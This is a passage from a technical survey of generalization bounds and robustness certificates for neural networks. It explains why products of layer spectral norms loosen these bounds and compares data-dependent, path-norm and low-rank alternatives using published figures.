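Both parts of the bound can be far too large. The product of the later layers' norms may be much larger than those layers' actual sensitivity, for the reasons given earlier. The earlier layers' norms can also overestimate the length of the vectors those layers produce, as they do in the wide random networks that Dirksen and colleagues analyzed.

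The inequality is still widely used. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports that researchers have extended it to graph networks and adversarial settings, but that it sets the noise level from spectral norms alone, which makes it hard to use other structure in the weights. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that most norm-based bounds still depend on a product of norms.

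### The cost of a slack factor

If the product is $c$ times the true Lipschitz constant, the main term of either bound is $c$ times what it would be if the product were exact. The term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so offsetting this factor takes $c^2$ times as many training examples, ignoring logarithms.

In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, the product was 1,126 times the steepest slope on the grid. The square of this ratio is about 1.27 million, so a guarantee that would require 1,000 examples with an exact product requires 1.27 billion. For their ten-layer MNIST network, the ratio was 42,000, and its square could be as high as 1.8 billion. For ResNet50, with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, the squared ratio could be as high as $10^{80}$.

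Bounds that count the weights instead of measuring their size can give a guarantee for ResNet50 with far fewer examples. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many examples a set of classifiers can label in every possible way, require a number of examples on the order of the depth times the number of weights. For a network with 50 layers and about 25 million weights, that is a little over a billion, again ignoring logarithms. This is still about a thousand times the size of ImageNet, but it is far less than the spectral bound requires when the product is this large.

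Combining the two approaches reduces the effect of slack on the required sample size. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives a bound in which the sample size grows with the product to the power $2p/(p+2)$ instead of 2, for a chosen $p$ between 0 and 2. A slack factor of 1,126 then multiplies the sample size by 1,126 at $p=2$ and by about 108 at $p=1$. However, the sample size also grows with the width to a power between 1 and 1.5, and the bound is small only if the weight matrices have few large singular values.

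### Why the true constant cannot replace the product

A trained network's Lipschitz constant can't replace the product bound in the formula, even if the constant is known to be 10 and the product is 10,000, because the theorem applies to a whole set of networks. For a single network chosen before anyone sees the data, the generalization gap is at most about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ whatever the network's Lipschitz constant. But training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every network that training might have chosen. The proofs describe that set by the norms of the layers, and it contains networks with much larger Lipschitz constants than the trained one.

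Two members of the set can have very different Lipschitz constants. With ten layers, Network A has a true constant of 100,000. If all ten layers were $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ instead of alternating, the constant would be ten billion, equal to the product of the spectral norms. Both networks have the same spectral norms, Frobenius norms and row lengths, so both theorems give them the same limit at the same margin when the reference matrices are zero.

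Bartlett and colleagues prove that the dependence on the product is unavoidable for the set as a whole. They use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set $\mathcal F$ of functions can match random signs $\epsilon_i=\pm1$ at the training inputs. For ReLU networks with one output and a product of norms of at most $r$, they show that

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i f(x_i)\ \ge\ \frac{c_0\,r}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}$$

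for some fixed $c_0>0$. If all inputs have length $B$, the right-hand side is $c_0rB/\sqrt n$, which has the same dependence on the product, the input length and the sample size as their upper bound.

The proof hides linear functions inside deep networks. For any vector $a$,

$$a^{\top}x=\max(0,a^{\top}x)-\max(0,-a^{\top}x),$$

so two neurons in the first layer can compute the two parts, any number of middle layers can pass them on unchanged, and the last layer can subtract them. This is Network C with zero biases, and its norms multiply to $2\|a\|$. The set therefore contains every linear function with $\|a\|\le r/2$, and the complexity of linear functions is easy to calculate.

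The same construction shows what the lower bound means for data. Suppose the $n$ inputs are perpendicular to one another, each has length $B$, and somebody assigns them arbitrary labels $y_i=\pm1$. The vector $a=\frac{\gamma}{B^2}\sum_i y_ix_i$ gives every example the correct sign and a score of size $\gamma$. Its length is $\gamma\sqrt n/B$, so the network belongs to the set as long as

$$n\le\Big(\frac{rB}{2\gamma}\Big)^2 .$$

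Up to that number of examples, some network in the set fits pure noise perfectly, so no guarantee that covers the whole set can be informative. The number grows with $r^2$, so such a guarantee cannot avoid the quadratic dependence on $r$ described in the previous section. The argument only works for up to as many examples as there are input dimensions, because it needs the inputs to be perpendicular to each other.

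Golowich and colleagues strengthened the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt h$, so limits on the spectral norms alone cannot give a width-independent guarantee. A further term, such as the correction factor, is needed. They also describe a case in which the product is exactly the right measure. If every layer, including the first, has a single neuron, all the later weights are single numbers, and the gap scales as $rB/\sqrt n$ at any depth. The correction factor is unnecessarily large for these networks. With the reference matrices at zero, it is at least $K^{3/2}$, because the row lengths of a matrix always add up to at least its spectral norm.

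The product can be loose for the trained network but tight for the set of networks the generalization bound covers. A better algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants tightens only the estimate for the trained network. Improving the generalization bound requires a smaller set that still contains the networks training produces.

### A bound from the Lipschitz constant alone

One candidate for a smaller set is all functions whose true Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, with no mention of weights. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, calculated its complexity. If the inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1 in $d\ge3$ dimensions, the gap for margin $\gamma$ is at most of order

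$$\frac{L}{\gamma}\,n^{-1/d},$$

with a constant that depends on $d$. The complexity itself shrinks at exactly this rate for some distributions, so a better proof would not help.

Halving a term proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ takes four times as many examples, while halving one proportional to $n^{-1/d}$ takes $2^d$ times as many. That factor is 8 in three dimensions and about $10^{236}$ for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

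The slow rate comes from how little a Lipschitz constant restricts a function away from the data. If $L=10$ and $\gamma=1$, a function can go from a score of $-1$ to a score of $+1$ over a distance of 0.2. A grid with this spacing has six points along each side of the cube, or $6^d$ in total, and however these points are labeled, some function in the set fits the labels. The grid has 216 points in three dimensions and about $10^{610}$ in 784 dimensions. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that when only the Lipschitz constant is restricted, one way to maximize the margin is to give every input the label of its nearest training example.

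For the same reason, a formula like $LB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ cannot hold for neural networks in general. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can approximate any Lipschitz function on the cube without becoming much steeper than it, so they too can fit arbitrary labels on such a grid. A bound with the true Lipschitz constant and the $1/\sqrt n$ rate must also use some other information about the network.

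In low dimensions, a bound that uses the Lipschitz constant alone can be the better choice. For two-dimensional inputs, the complexity falls as $\sqrt{\ln n}/\sqrt n$, almost as fast as in the spectral bounds. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, which has two inputs, such a bound would avoid the slack factor of 1,126 but add a slowly growing logarithm and a different constant. The relevant dimension is that of the region containing the inputs, because von Luxburg and Bousquet also bound the complexity by the number of small balls needed to cover that region. If images lay on a smooth 12-dimensional surface, halving the gap would take about 4,096 times as many examples, which is far less than the factor of $10^{236}$ but much more than the factor of four in the spectral bounds.

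### Different bounds for the same function

Diagonal rescaling changes the spectral bounds without changing the function. In the earlier example, rescaling one neuron by 100 raised the product from 6 to 200. With the reference matrices at zero, the correction factor drops from 4.0 to 2.9, but the main term of the first bound still grows by a factor of 24. The margins are unchanged, yet the theorem requires about 570 times as many examples for the rescaled network.

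Rescaling whole layers by factors that cancel doesn't change the bound. For example, doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ preserves both the product of spectral norms and the ratios $\|W_k\|_F/\|W_k\|$. Neyshabur and colleagues use this in their proof to make all the spectral norms equal. The bound changes only when neurons in the same layer are rescaled by different factors.

A simple remedy is to compute the bound for many rescaled versions of a trained network and keep the smallest value. This doesn't lower the probability that the bound is correct, because each theorem holds for all weights at once. The 18% reduction in the product that Kuang and colleagues achieved on an MNIST network would cut the required sample size by about a third if the correction factor stayed the same.

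### Values on real networks

Published values of these bounds are rare and usually leave out constants and logarithms. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) compares several bounds, along with the VC dimension, for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The best earlier bound, from Bartlett and colleagues, was about $10^{15}$, far above the VC dimension. A bound expressed this way becomes informative once the number of examples exceeds its value. With a million examples, the limit on the error rate would be about $\sqrt{10^{15}/10^6}$, or 32,000.

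Because the value contains the square of the product, a product 32,000 times smaller would reduce it to a million. That is a factor of only 1.7 per layer over 19 layers. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer networks, the product exceeded the steepest known slope by larger factors, 2.0 and 2.9 per layer. An overestimate of the usual size could therefore account for most of the gap between $10^{15}$ and a realistic sample size.

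Removing the slack would not be enough for every version of the bound, however. Bartlett and colleagues give explicit constants for the case where one fixes limits on the norms in advance. The main term is then

$$72\,\ln(2h)\,\ln(n)\ \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_k\|W_k\|\ \times\ \text{correction factor},$$

where $h$ also counts the inputs. Consider a network with two layers of weights, 784 inputs and at most 784 neurons in its hidden layer, and 60,000 training images of equal length, as many as MNIST has. With the reference matrices at zero, the correction factor is at least $2^{3/2}\approx2.8$. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,B\prod_k\|W_k\|$, because the vector of scores is at most $B\prod_k\|W_k\|$ long. The main term is therefore at least 48 for any threshold that some example exceeds, even if the slack factor is 1. Some of this comes from a choice that keeps the formula simple. With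 the best choice at that step, which the paper also gives, the minimum is about 4, which is still vacuous.

Golowich and colleagues point out that the factor $K^{3/2}$ also makes the bound trivial once the depth $K$ exceeds roughly the cube root of the sample size, even if the product of spectral norms stays constant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that depth is 39 for MNIST and about 106 for ImageNet.

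Neyshabur and colleagues compare their bound with one based on the number of weights, in the most favourable case, where $B\prod_k\|W_k\|/\gamma$ is about 1. Their bound is smaller only if $\|W_k\|_F^2/\|W_k\|^2$, a soft count of the large singular values, is well below $h/K$. For a large square matrix of independent random numbers, this count is about $h/4$. So for a ten-layer network with unstructured random weights, the weight-counting bound would be smaller even if the product of spectral norms equalled the network's Lipschitz constant.

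*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) nevertheless calls the product "more of a technicality" and treats the distance between the weights and the reference matrices as the meaningful part of the bound. It argues that networks whose spectral norms all equal 1 still form a rich set, so something else must measure their complexity. This is reasonable for networks deliberately constrained this way, but for an ordinary ResNet50 the product is so large that it almost entirely determines the bound's value.

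### What a vacuous value means

A vacuous bound, such as the statement that an error rate is below 32,000, is still true, and the network may still generalize well. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found that the best norm-based bounds they tried were vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way. But they obtained informative bounds for networks with random noise in their weights by numerically optimizing a bound from the same general framework that Neyshabur and colleagues used. The spectral bound instead uses the product of spectral norms to limit the worst-case effect of the noise.

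A bound can be too loose to give a useful number and still help compare networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms was larger with random labels, and it rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, while the sum of squared weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. By this measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100.

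These comparisons used one architecture and one training method, so much of the overestimate may have been common to all the networks and cancelled out when they were compared. The agreement is less reliable across a wider range of networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites evidence that norm-based bounds sometimes correlate negatively with generalization, meaning that networks with larger bounds tend to do better on new data.

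The computed values count against one explanation of why deep networks generalize, which is that training keeps the product of their norms small relative to their margins. The product is not small enough in ordinary deep networks, and the lower bound shows that a better proof for the same set of networks could not remove the dependence on it. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether an average measured on the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Later researchers applied this idea to whole layers in bounds that use the Jacobians and the lengths of the hidden vectors at the training examples.

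## Generalization bounds that measure sensitivity instead

The spectral margin bounds assume the worst about how far the scores move when the weights change. At a particular input $x$, one can measure this movement instead. If layer $k$'s weights change by a small matrix $U_k$, the scores move by at most about

$$\|J_k(x)\|\ \|U_k\|\ \|a_{k-1}(x)\| .$$

Here $a_{k-1}(x)$ is the vector that layer $k$ receives, and $J_k(x)$ is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the output of the layer's matrix. If network A has ten layers and its input has length 1 and two positive coordinates, the vector reaching the fifth layer has length 100 and the Jacobian there has norm 1,000. A change $U_5$ to that layer's matrix therefore moves the scores by at most 100,000 times $\|U_5\|$. The spectral margin bounds would instead multiply $\|U_5\|$ by the product of the other nine norms, which is a billion.

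There are two obstacles to using the measured values. The estimate holds only for changes too small to switch any gates. It also gives no guarantee for new inputs, because the weights were trained on the same examples used for the measurement. The bounds below differ mainly in how they deal with these obstacles.

### Compressing the network

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues replace the trained network with a simpler one that gives nearly the same scores on the training examples. If the simpler network can be described by $q$ numbers, each with few possible values, its error rate on new examples is at most the original network's $\hat R_\gamma$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{q/n}$.

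How small $q$ can be depends on how the layers treat random noise. A matrix $W$ stretches a vector of independent standard normal numbers to an expected squared length of $\|W\|_F^2$. The layer cushion $\mu_k$ compares this with what the matrix does to real data. It is the largest number for which

$$\mu_k\,\|W_k\|_F\,\|a_{k-1}(x)\|\le\|W_k\,a_{k-1}(x)\|$$

at every training example. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, the cushion is 0.995 if the data lie along the first coordinate and 0.0995 if they lie along the second. A large cushion means that the data follow the directions the matrix stretches most, while noise spreads over all directions and fades by comparison. The interlayer cushion $\mu_{k\to}$ is the same quantity for the Jacobians from layer $k$ to the layers after it, taking the smallest value. By definition it is at most one divided by the square root of the layer's width.

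The compression algorithm draws random matrices with entries $\pm1$ before anyone sees the data. For each layer it stores only the inner products of the weights with these matrices, and rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from them. The resulting error behaves like random noise, which later layers damp. In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, noise with a tenth of the length of a layer's input faded rapidly over the following layers. The final bound is

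$$\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{cK\,\max_x\|f(x)\|}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{1}{\mu_k^2\,\mu_{k\to}^2}}\,\right),$$

where $c$ is the largest factor by which the ReLUs shorten a layer's vector. A further condition, called interlayer smoothness, limits the effect of gates that the noise switches.

The sum acts as an effective number of parameters, and layers contribute very different amounts to it. In VGG-19, three later layers, each with 1.2 to 2.4 million weights, contribute only 23,000 to 37,000 apiece, while one early layer with 590,000 weights contributes 3.5 million. The seven layers for which Arora and colleagues give values add up to 4.2 million, compared with 50,000 training images.

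The guarantee covers only the compressed network, because the original can agree with it on the training examples and still behave differently on new ones. Arora and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to the original by showing that the noise properties hold for all inputs, but they leave this to future work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021) uses a compression scheme based on similar cushions to prove a bound for uncompressed fully connected networks.

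### Carrying conditions over to new data

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves a bound for the original, uncompressed ReLU network. The bound requires that, on the training data, the hidden vectors are short, the Jacobians between layers are small, and every neuron's input (its pre-activation) is far enough from zero.

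The proof shows one condition at a time that it also holds for most new examples. Suppose the conditions for the early layers hold at some input. Then random noise in the weights barely changes the quantities in the next condition, at training inputs and new inputs alike. A property that survives noise depends only on rough values of the weights, so it carries over from the training data to new data. The next layer's condition can then build on it. The number of conditions grows with depth, which costs the bound a factor of $K$:

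$$\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{K\,\|W-Z\|_F}{\sigma^*\sqrt n}\right).$$

$Z$ is the initial weights of all the layers, and $\sigma^*$ is the largest noise level for which the argument works. $1/\sigma^*$ contains the measured lengths and Jacobians, a factor of the square root of the width, and a new term inversely proportional to the smallest pre-activation in absolute value. If no gate switches, noise is easy to follow because it passes through a fixed linear map. A single neuron close to its switching point on one training example is enough to make the new term large, because even a little noise could switch its gate.

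On MNIST networks with 40 neurons per hidden layer, the terms without pre-activations were typically between 1 and 100 and grew with depth $K$ like $1.57^K$. The corresponding product of spectral norms reached values between $10^3$ and $10^5$ and grew like $2.15^K$, so its ratio to those terms increased about 23-fold with every ten layers. But the pre-activation term made the complete bound orders of magnitude larger than the product-based ones, except in an experiment with 28 layers, where the complete bound was smaller.

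A rough calculation shows how large this term can be. Ten hidden layers of 40 neurons have 24 million pre-activations on 60,000 images. If these were independent standard normal numbers, the smallest in magnitude would be about $5\times10^{-8}$. Doubling the number of images would halve it, while $\sqrt n$ would grow by a factor of only 1.4, so the bound would get worse with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter found that ignoring the half of each layer's neurons closest to zero reduces the term to about 100, but the theorem does not allow ignoring them.

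### Building the limits into the loss

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid the pre-activation term by assuming a smooth activation function. They change the loss so that it counts an input as an error if the network is too sensitive there. Let $z(x)$ be the original loss, between 0 and 1. The new loss is

$$\tilde z(x)=1-(1-z(x))\,\prod_i I_i(x),$$

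with one factor $I_i$ for the length of each hidden vector and one for the Jacobian between each pair of layers. A factor is 1 while its quantity stays within a chosen limit and falls steadily to 0 at twice the limit.

If the limits are set at the largest values on the training data, the training loss stays the same. At any other input the new loss is at least as large as the old one, so an upper bound on the new loss also bounds the old one. The new loss becomes flat wherever the network is too steep, which limits the loss's sensitivity at all inputs and lets the standard proof work without a product of norms. The method needs Jacobians between all pairs of layers because the factors also depend on the hidden vectors and must not change too quickly.

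The cost is an additional term for how fast the Jacobians change. In a simplified version of the theorem, the main part of the bound is proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}+K^3\sigma^2\Big)\,\frac{t}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest Jacobian norm between layers and $t$ is the greatest length of any input or hidden vector. With ten layers, $\sigma=10$ and $\gamma=1$, the first term in the bracket is 10 and the second is 100,000. The full theorem is less crude because it uses a separate value for each pair of layers. For ReLU networks, whose derivatives jump, the same method brings back the smallest pre-activation.

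Wei and Ma compared only the leading term of their bound with the product of spectral norms in residual networks of 10 to 28 layers trained on CIFAR-10. The leading term was much smaller and appeared to grow slowly with depth. Penalizing the Jacobians during training also reduced the test error, for example from 10.4% to 8.3% without data augmentation. This suggests that the measured quantities matter for generalization, although it does not test the bound's value.

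*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* adapts the technique to shared weights. If a layer applies a filter at 56 by 56 positions, its full matrix contains 3,136 copies of the filter and has 56 times the filter's Frobenius norm. The paper's bound counts each filter once. For one convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer, the bound uses $b$, the greatest hidden length on the training data, instead of a worst-case length. Extending this limit to new images adds a term proportional to $1/b$. For deeper networks, sensitivities measured on the training data replace the spectral norms.

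### A margin that covers every layer

In a second paper, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, change the definition of the margin. Write the network as a chain of layers $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and perturb all of them at once:

$$a_k=f_k(a_{k-1})+\delta_k\,\|a_{k-1}\| .$$

The all-layer margin $m(x)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_k\|\delta_k\|^2}$ that makes the network misclassify $x$, where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation to layer $k$. Suppose a network has ten layers that each multiply a single number by 10, and the sign of the output is the label. The input 1 gives an output of ten billion, but its all-layer margin is 10. This is because perturbed layer $k$ multiplies by $10+\delta_k$, so setting one $\delta_k$ to $-10$ makes the output zero, which is no longer positive.

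This margin is easy to control when the weights change. Suppose another network has layers $\hat f_k$. Adding $(f_k(a_{k-1})-\hat f_k(a_{k-1}))/\|a_{k-1}\|$ to each perturbation reproduces the first network's hidden vectors exactly. The two all-layer margins therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{\sum_k\|f_k-\hat f_k\|^2}$, where the norm is the largest ratio of output length to input length. The differences between layers add up, and later layers don't magnify them. For networks with no training errors, the error rate on new examples is then at most of order

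$$\frac{\sum_k C_k}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{m(x_i)^2}}\;(\ln n)^2,$$

plus a small remainder. $C_k$ measures the size of the set of possible layers $k$. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues does not contradict this, because it concerns the margin of the output alone.

To a first approximation, the all-layer margin $m(x)$ is at least the ordinary margin divided by $\sqrt{\sum_k\|J_k\|^2\|a_{k-1}\|^2}$. This denominator contains the sensitivities from the start of this section. A rigorous version again requires smooth activations and terms for how quickly the Jacobians change. For ReLU networks, the theorem holds with $m(x)$ itself, but Wei and Ma expect its exact value to be hard to compute. Searching for a small harmful perturbation gives only an upper bound on $m(x)$, and the guarantee requires a lower bound.

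They also used such a search during training, which lowered one residual network's error from 4.15% to 3.42% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.1% to 19.1% on CIFAR-100.

### Path norms

Path norms depend only on the weights, so they don't require a property measured on training examples to hold on new ones. A path runs from an input through one neuron per layer to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The $L^1$ path norm is the sum of the absolute values of all paths, including those that start at a bias. Diagonal rescaling leaves this norm unchanged because the factor on a neuron's incoming weight cancels the factor on its outgoing weight.

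A network has far too many paths to list, but if it has no max-pooling, one forward pass is enough to compute the path norm. The pass uses the absolute value of every weight and takes a vector of ones as input, and the path norm is the sum of the outputs. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition and the calculation to skip connections, biases and max-pooling.

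The path norm bounds the Lipschitz constant for largest-coordinate distance if one takes the largest sum for any single output instead of the total. This path norm is never larger than the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums, and the two are equal after a suitable rescaling. For a pair of layers from network A, it is 10, which equals the true constant, while the product of row sums is 100. For network B it is 2, twice the true constant, because it adds the absolute values for both neurons even though they are never active together. For a chain of 20 copies of network B, the path norm and the product bound are therefore both about a million.

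Path norms compare less favourably with spectral norms. In a random layer of 1,000 neurons with He initialization, the absolute weights in each row add up to about 36, while the spectral norm is about 2.83. Each such layer multiplies the path norm by about the larger number. The choice of distance can explain a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, but not a gap that compounds with depth.

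Gonon and colleagues prove a generalization bound proportional to

$$\frac{B\,r}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{K\ln(Pk)+\ln(d_{\rm in}d_{\rm out})},$$

where $r$ is the path norm, $B$ limits the input coordinates, $P$ is the number of kinds of max-pooling and $k$ the largest pooling window. They evaluated it for ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. It would have to shrink by roughly 30 orders of magnitude to match the observed generalization error. Removing many of the weights by standard methods reduced it by up to 13 orders of magnitude, which still leaves about 17. The square root is only about 8 for 18 layers, one type of pooling over nine values, 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes. Almost all of the excess must therefore come from the path norm and the margin.

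A follow-up paper, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024), addresses the step where the product enters the older proofs. It bounds how far the output moves when the weights change by using the distance between the path values of the original and changed networks. For example, changing two consecutive weights from 3 and 2 to 300 and 0.02 leaves the path value at 6, so the distance is zero. The bound is sharper than earlier ones of its kind and applies to residual networks. It helps prove generalization bounds, but it does not by itself make them small.

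### Low rank

Another approach weakens the product's influence by using the fact that trained weight matrices often have few large singular values. Setting the adjustable number $p$ to 0 in the bound of Ledent and colleagues removes the product as a factor in the required sample size. For matrices of rank $r$, that size is then of order

$$\text{width}\times\text{depth}^2\times r,$$

instead of width² × depth² from counting parameters. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons and rank 10, this is a million examples instead of 100 million, ignoring logarithms. A refined version also replaces the product over the earlier layers with the measured lengths of the hidden vectors. The bound always keeps some dependence on the number of inputs, even at $p=2$, where one would expect a purely norm-based result.

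*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* uses the low rank of a network's response to noise in its weights. At a given input, small weight changes can affect the output of a ten-output network in at most ten independent ways, so controlling the noise equally in all $h^2$ directions of a layer with $h$ neurons is unnecessary. The paper's bound contains the number of outputs where earlier bounds had $h^2$. However, the directions that affect the output can differ between inputs, so the practical gain should depend on how much they overlap across a dataset.

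### What remains without the product

The published figures are hard to compare because most omit constants and logarithms, and some cover only part of a bound. The VGG-19 entries are expressed as a required number of examples. The 2 million figure is a minimum, based on the seven layers with published values and the most favourable possible margin.

| Bound | Network and data | Value without the product | Product-based value |
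|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | at least 2 million | about $10^{15}$ |
| Nagarajan and Kolter, terms without pre-activations | width 40, MNIST | 1 to 100 | up to $10^3$–$10^5$ |
| Nagarajan and Kolter, complete bound | width 40, MNIST | larger, except at 28 layers | smaller, except at 28 layers |
| Wei and Ma, leading term | residual networks, CIFAR-10 | much smaller | much larger |
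| Gonon and colleagues | ResNet18, ImageNet | about $10^{30}$ times too large | not reported |

Replacing the product can shrink a generalization bound by many orders of magnitude, but none of these complete bounds is known to be informative for an ordinary deep network. For VGG-19 with 50,000 images, even the minimum of 2 million effective parameters gives an error limit of about 6, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

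The all-layer margin shows how much would remain with perfect measurements. In a ReLU network without biases, a perturbation can cancel one layer's output completely, which makes all the scores equal. The perturbation needed is no larger than the layer's spectral norm, so $m(x)$ can never exceed the smallest spectral norm in the network. For a dense layer of width $h$, with the reference matrix at zero, Wei and Ma's complexity $C_k$ is at least about $\sqrt h\,\|W_k\|_F$. The main term is therefore at least of order

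$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_k\sqrt{h\,s_k},\qquad s_k=\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|^2},$$

where $s_k$ is the soft count of large singular values. If $s_k$ is the same number $s$ in every layer, the bound needs about $K^2hs$ examples, which is the same combination of depth, width and rank as in the low-rank bound. Ten layers of 1,000 neurons with $s=10$ again require a million, and at that sample size the factor $(ln\,n)^2$ makes the bound another 190 times larger.

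Measuring each weight matrix's distance from its initial value instead of from zero could greatly reduce the number of examples required. If training moved every matrix by only a tenth of its Frobenius norm, the requirement would fall from a million examples to 10,000 (ignoring logarithmic factors), fewer than MNIST has. Applying this to an ordinary ReLU network would still require a good lower bound on the all-layer margin, but the known bounds depend on the smallest pre-activation or the product of norms.

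## Robustness certificates computed from the product

A robustness certificate concerns a single trained network and a single input, unlike a spectral margin bound. A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore strengthens the certificate directly. If the product overestimates the constant by some factor, the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives class $j$ the highest score at the input $x$, with margin $m$. For any other class $i$, the difference $f_j-f_i$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $j$, −1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so changing the input by $\delta$ changes the difference by at most

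$$\sqrt2\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

The difference starts at $m$ or more, so class $j$ stays ahead as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This is the certified radius, and it remains valid if $L$ is any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues derive it geometrically, using the distance $m/\sqrt2$ from the score vector to the nearest one with a tie for first place. The formula is exact for a network that returns its two inputs as scores. At $(3,1)$ the margin is 2 and the radius is $\sqrt2$, which is the distance to the nearest tie, $(2,2)$.

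*Lipschitz-Margin Training* also gives a tighter version, which bounds each score difference separately. If $w_i$ is the row of the last weight matrix that produces the score of class $i$, then

$$r=\min_{i\ne j}\ \frac{f_j(x)-f_i(x)}{\|w_j-w_i\|\ \prod_{k<K}\|W_k\|}.$$

This radius is always at least as large as the one the simpler formula gives with the product bound, because $\|w_j-w_i\|\le\sqrt2\,\|W_K\|$. It can be much larger. For two classes with rows $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, $\sqrt2\,\|W_K\|$ is 20, but the difference between the rows has length 2. Most of the last layer's norm comes from the first coordinate, which changes both scores equally and so cannot affect the prediction.

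If the product is $c$ times the true constant, the certified radius is $c$ times smaller than the one the true constant would give. With Scaman and Virmaux's product of $3.62\times10^7$ for AlexNet and a margin of 10, the simpler formula gives a radius of about $2\times10^{-7}$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single level moves the image by 0.0039, which is about 20,000 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers no digital image except the original. The bound would have to be below about 1,800 to cover that one-level change.

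### Radii from tighter bounds

Few papers compute radii from several bounds on the same network, and those that do mostly use small MNIST classifiers. The table gives the radius from a tighter method divided by the radius from the product. In the last row, the numerator is the smallest perturbation that an attack found, which no valid certificate can exceed.

| MNIST network | Compared with the product | Ratio of radii |
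|---|---|---|
| Two layers of weights, width 1,024 (Weng and colleagues) | Fast-Lip, local | 1.5 |
| Three layers of weights, width 1,024 (Weng and colleagues) | Fast-Lip, local | 2.7 |
| Three layers, width 100 (Kuang and colleagues) | ECLipsE, global SDP | 1.5 |
| Three hidden layers, width 128, Jacobian penalty (Xu and Sivaranjani) | ECLipsE-Gen-Local | 6.1 |
| Small convolutional network (Tsuzuku and colleagues) | Smallest perturbation found | 81 |

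For the convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues also split the factor of 81 into three estimated parts. The product was 39.9 times the largest gradient found anywhere, that gradient was 1.13 times the largest found near the image, and a certificate based on the local value was 1.82 times smaller than the perturbation found by the attack. Sampling can miss the steepest points, so the product's true slack may be below 39.9. But if the estimates are roughly right, an exact global constant would have enlarged the certified radius about 40 times, and local constants would have added only another 13%. The factor of 1.82 would remain even with exact constants if the attack had found the smallest perturbation, because a Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the margin fell at the steepest possible rate all the way.

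### Large norms and fragile networks

A large product gives a small certified radius, but the lack of a guarantee beyond that radius does not show that adversarial examples exist there. The confusion between the two comes partly from a table in the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which lists AlexNet's layer norms as 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutions and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected layers.

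Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the table shows that "instabilities can appear as soon as in the first convolutional layer", and that it is consistent with the adversarial examples they had found. Their next paragraph gives the warning about large bounds described earlier. Individual entries are even less informative than the product. AlexNet's last two layers both have norm 4, but dividing the weights and biases of the first by 4 and multiplying the weights of the second by 4 would change the norms to 1 and 16 without changing the function.

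Later papers describe the table in different ways. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues used the product to explain why networks are not robust, although the global constant often gives a very loose bound. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, credits them with the idea that one can prove robustness from the layers' constants, which is closer to their own warning. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) credits them with the idea that limiting spectral norms could improve robustness. Szegedy and colleagues did propose penalizing the norms, but they suggested it as a way to improve generalization.

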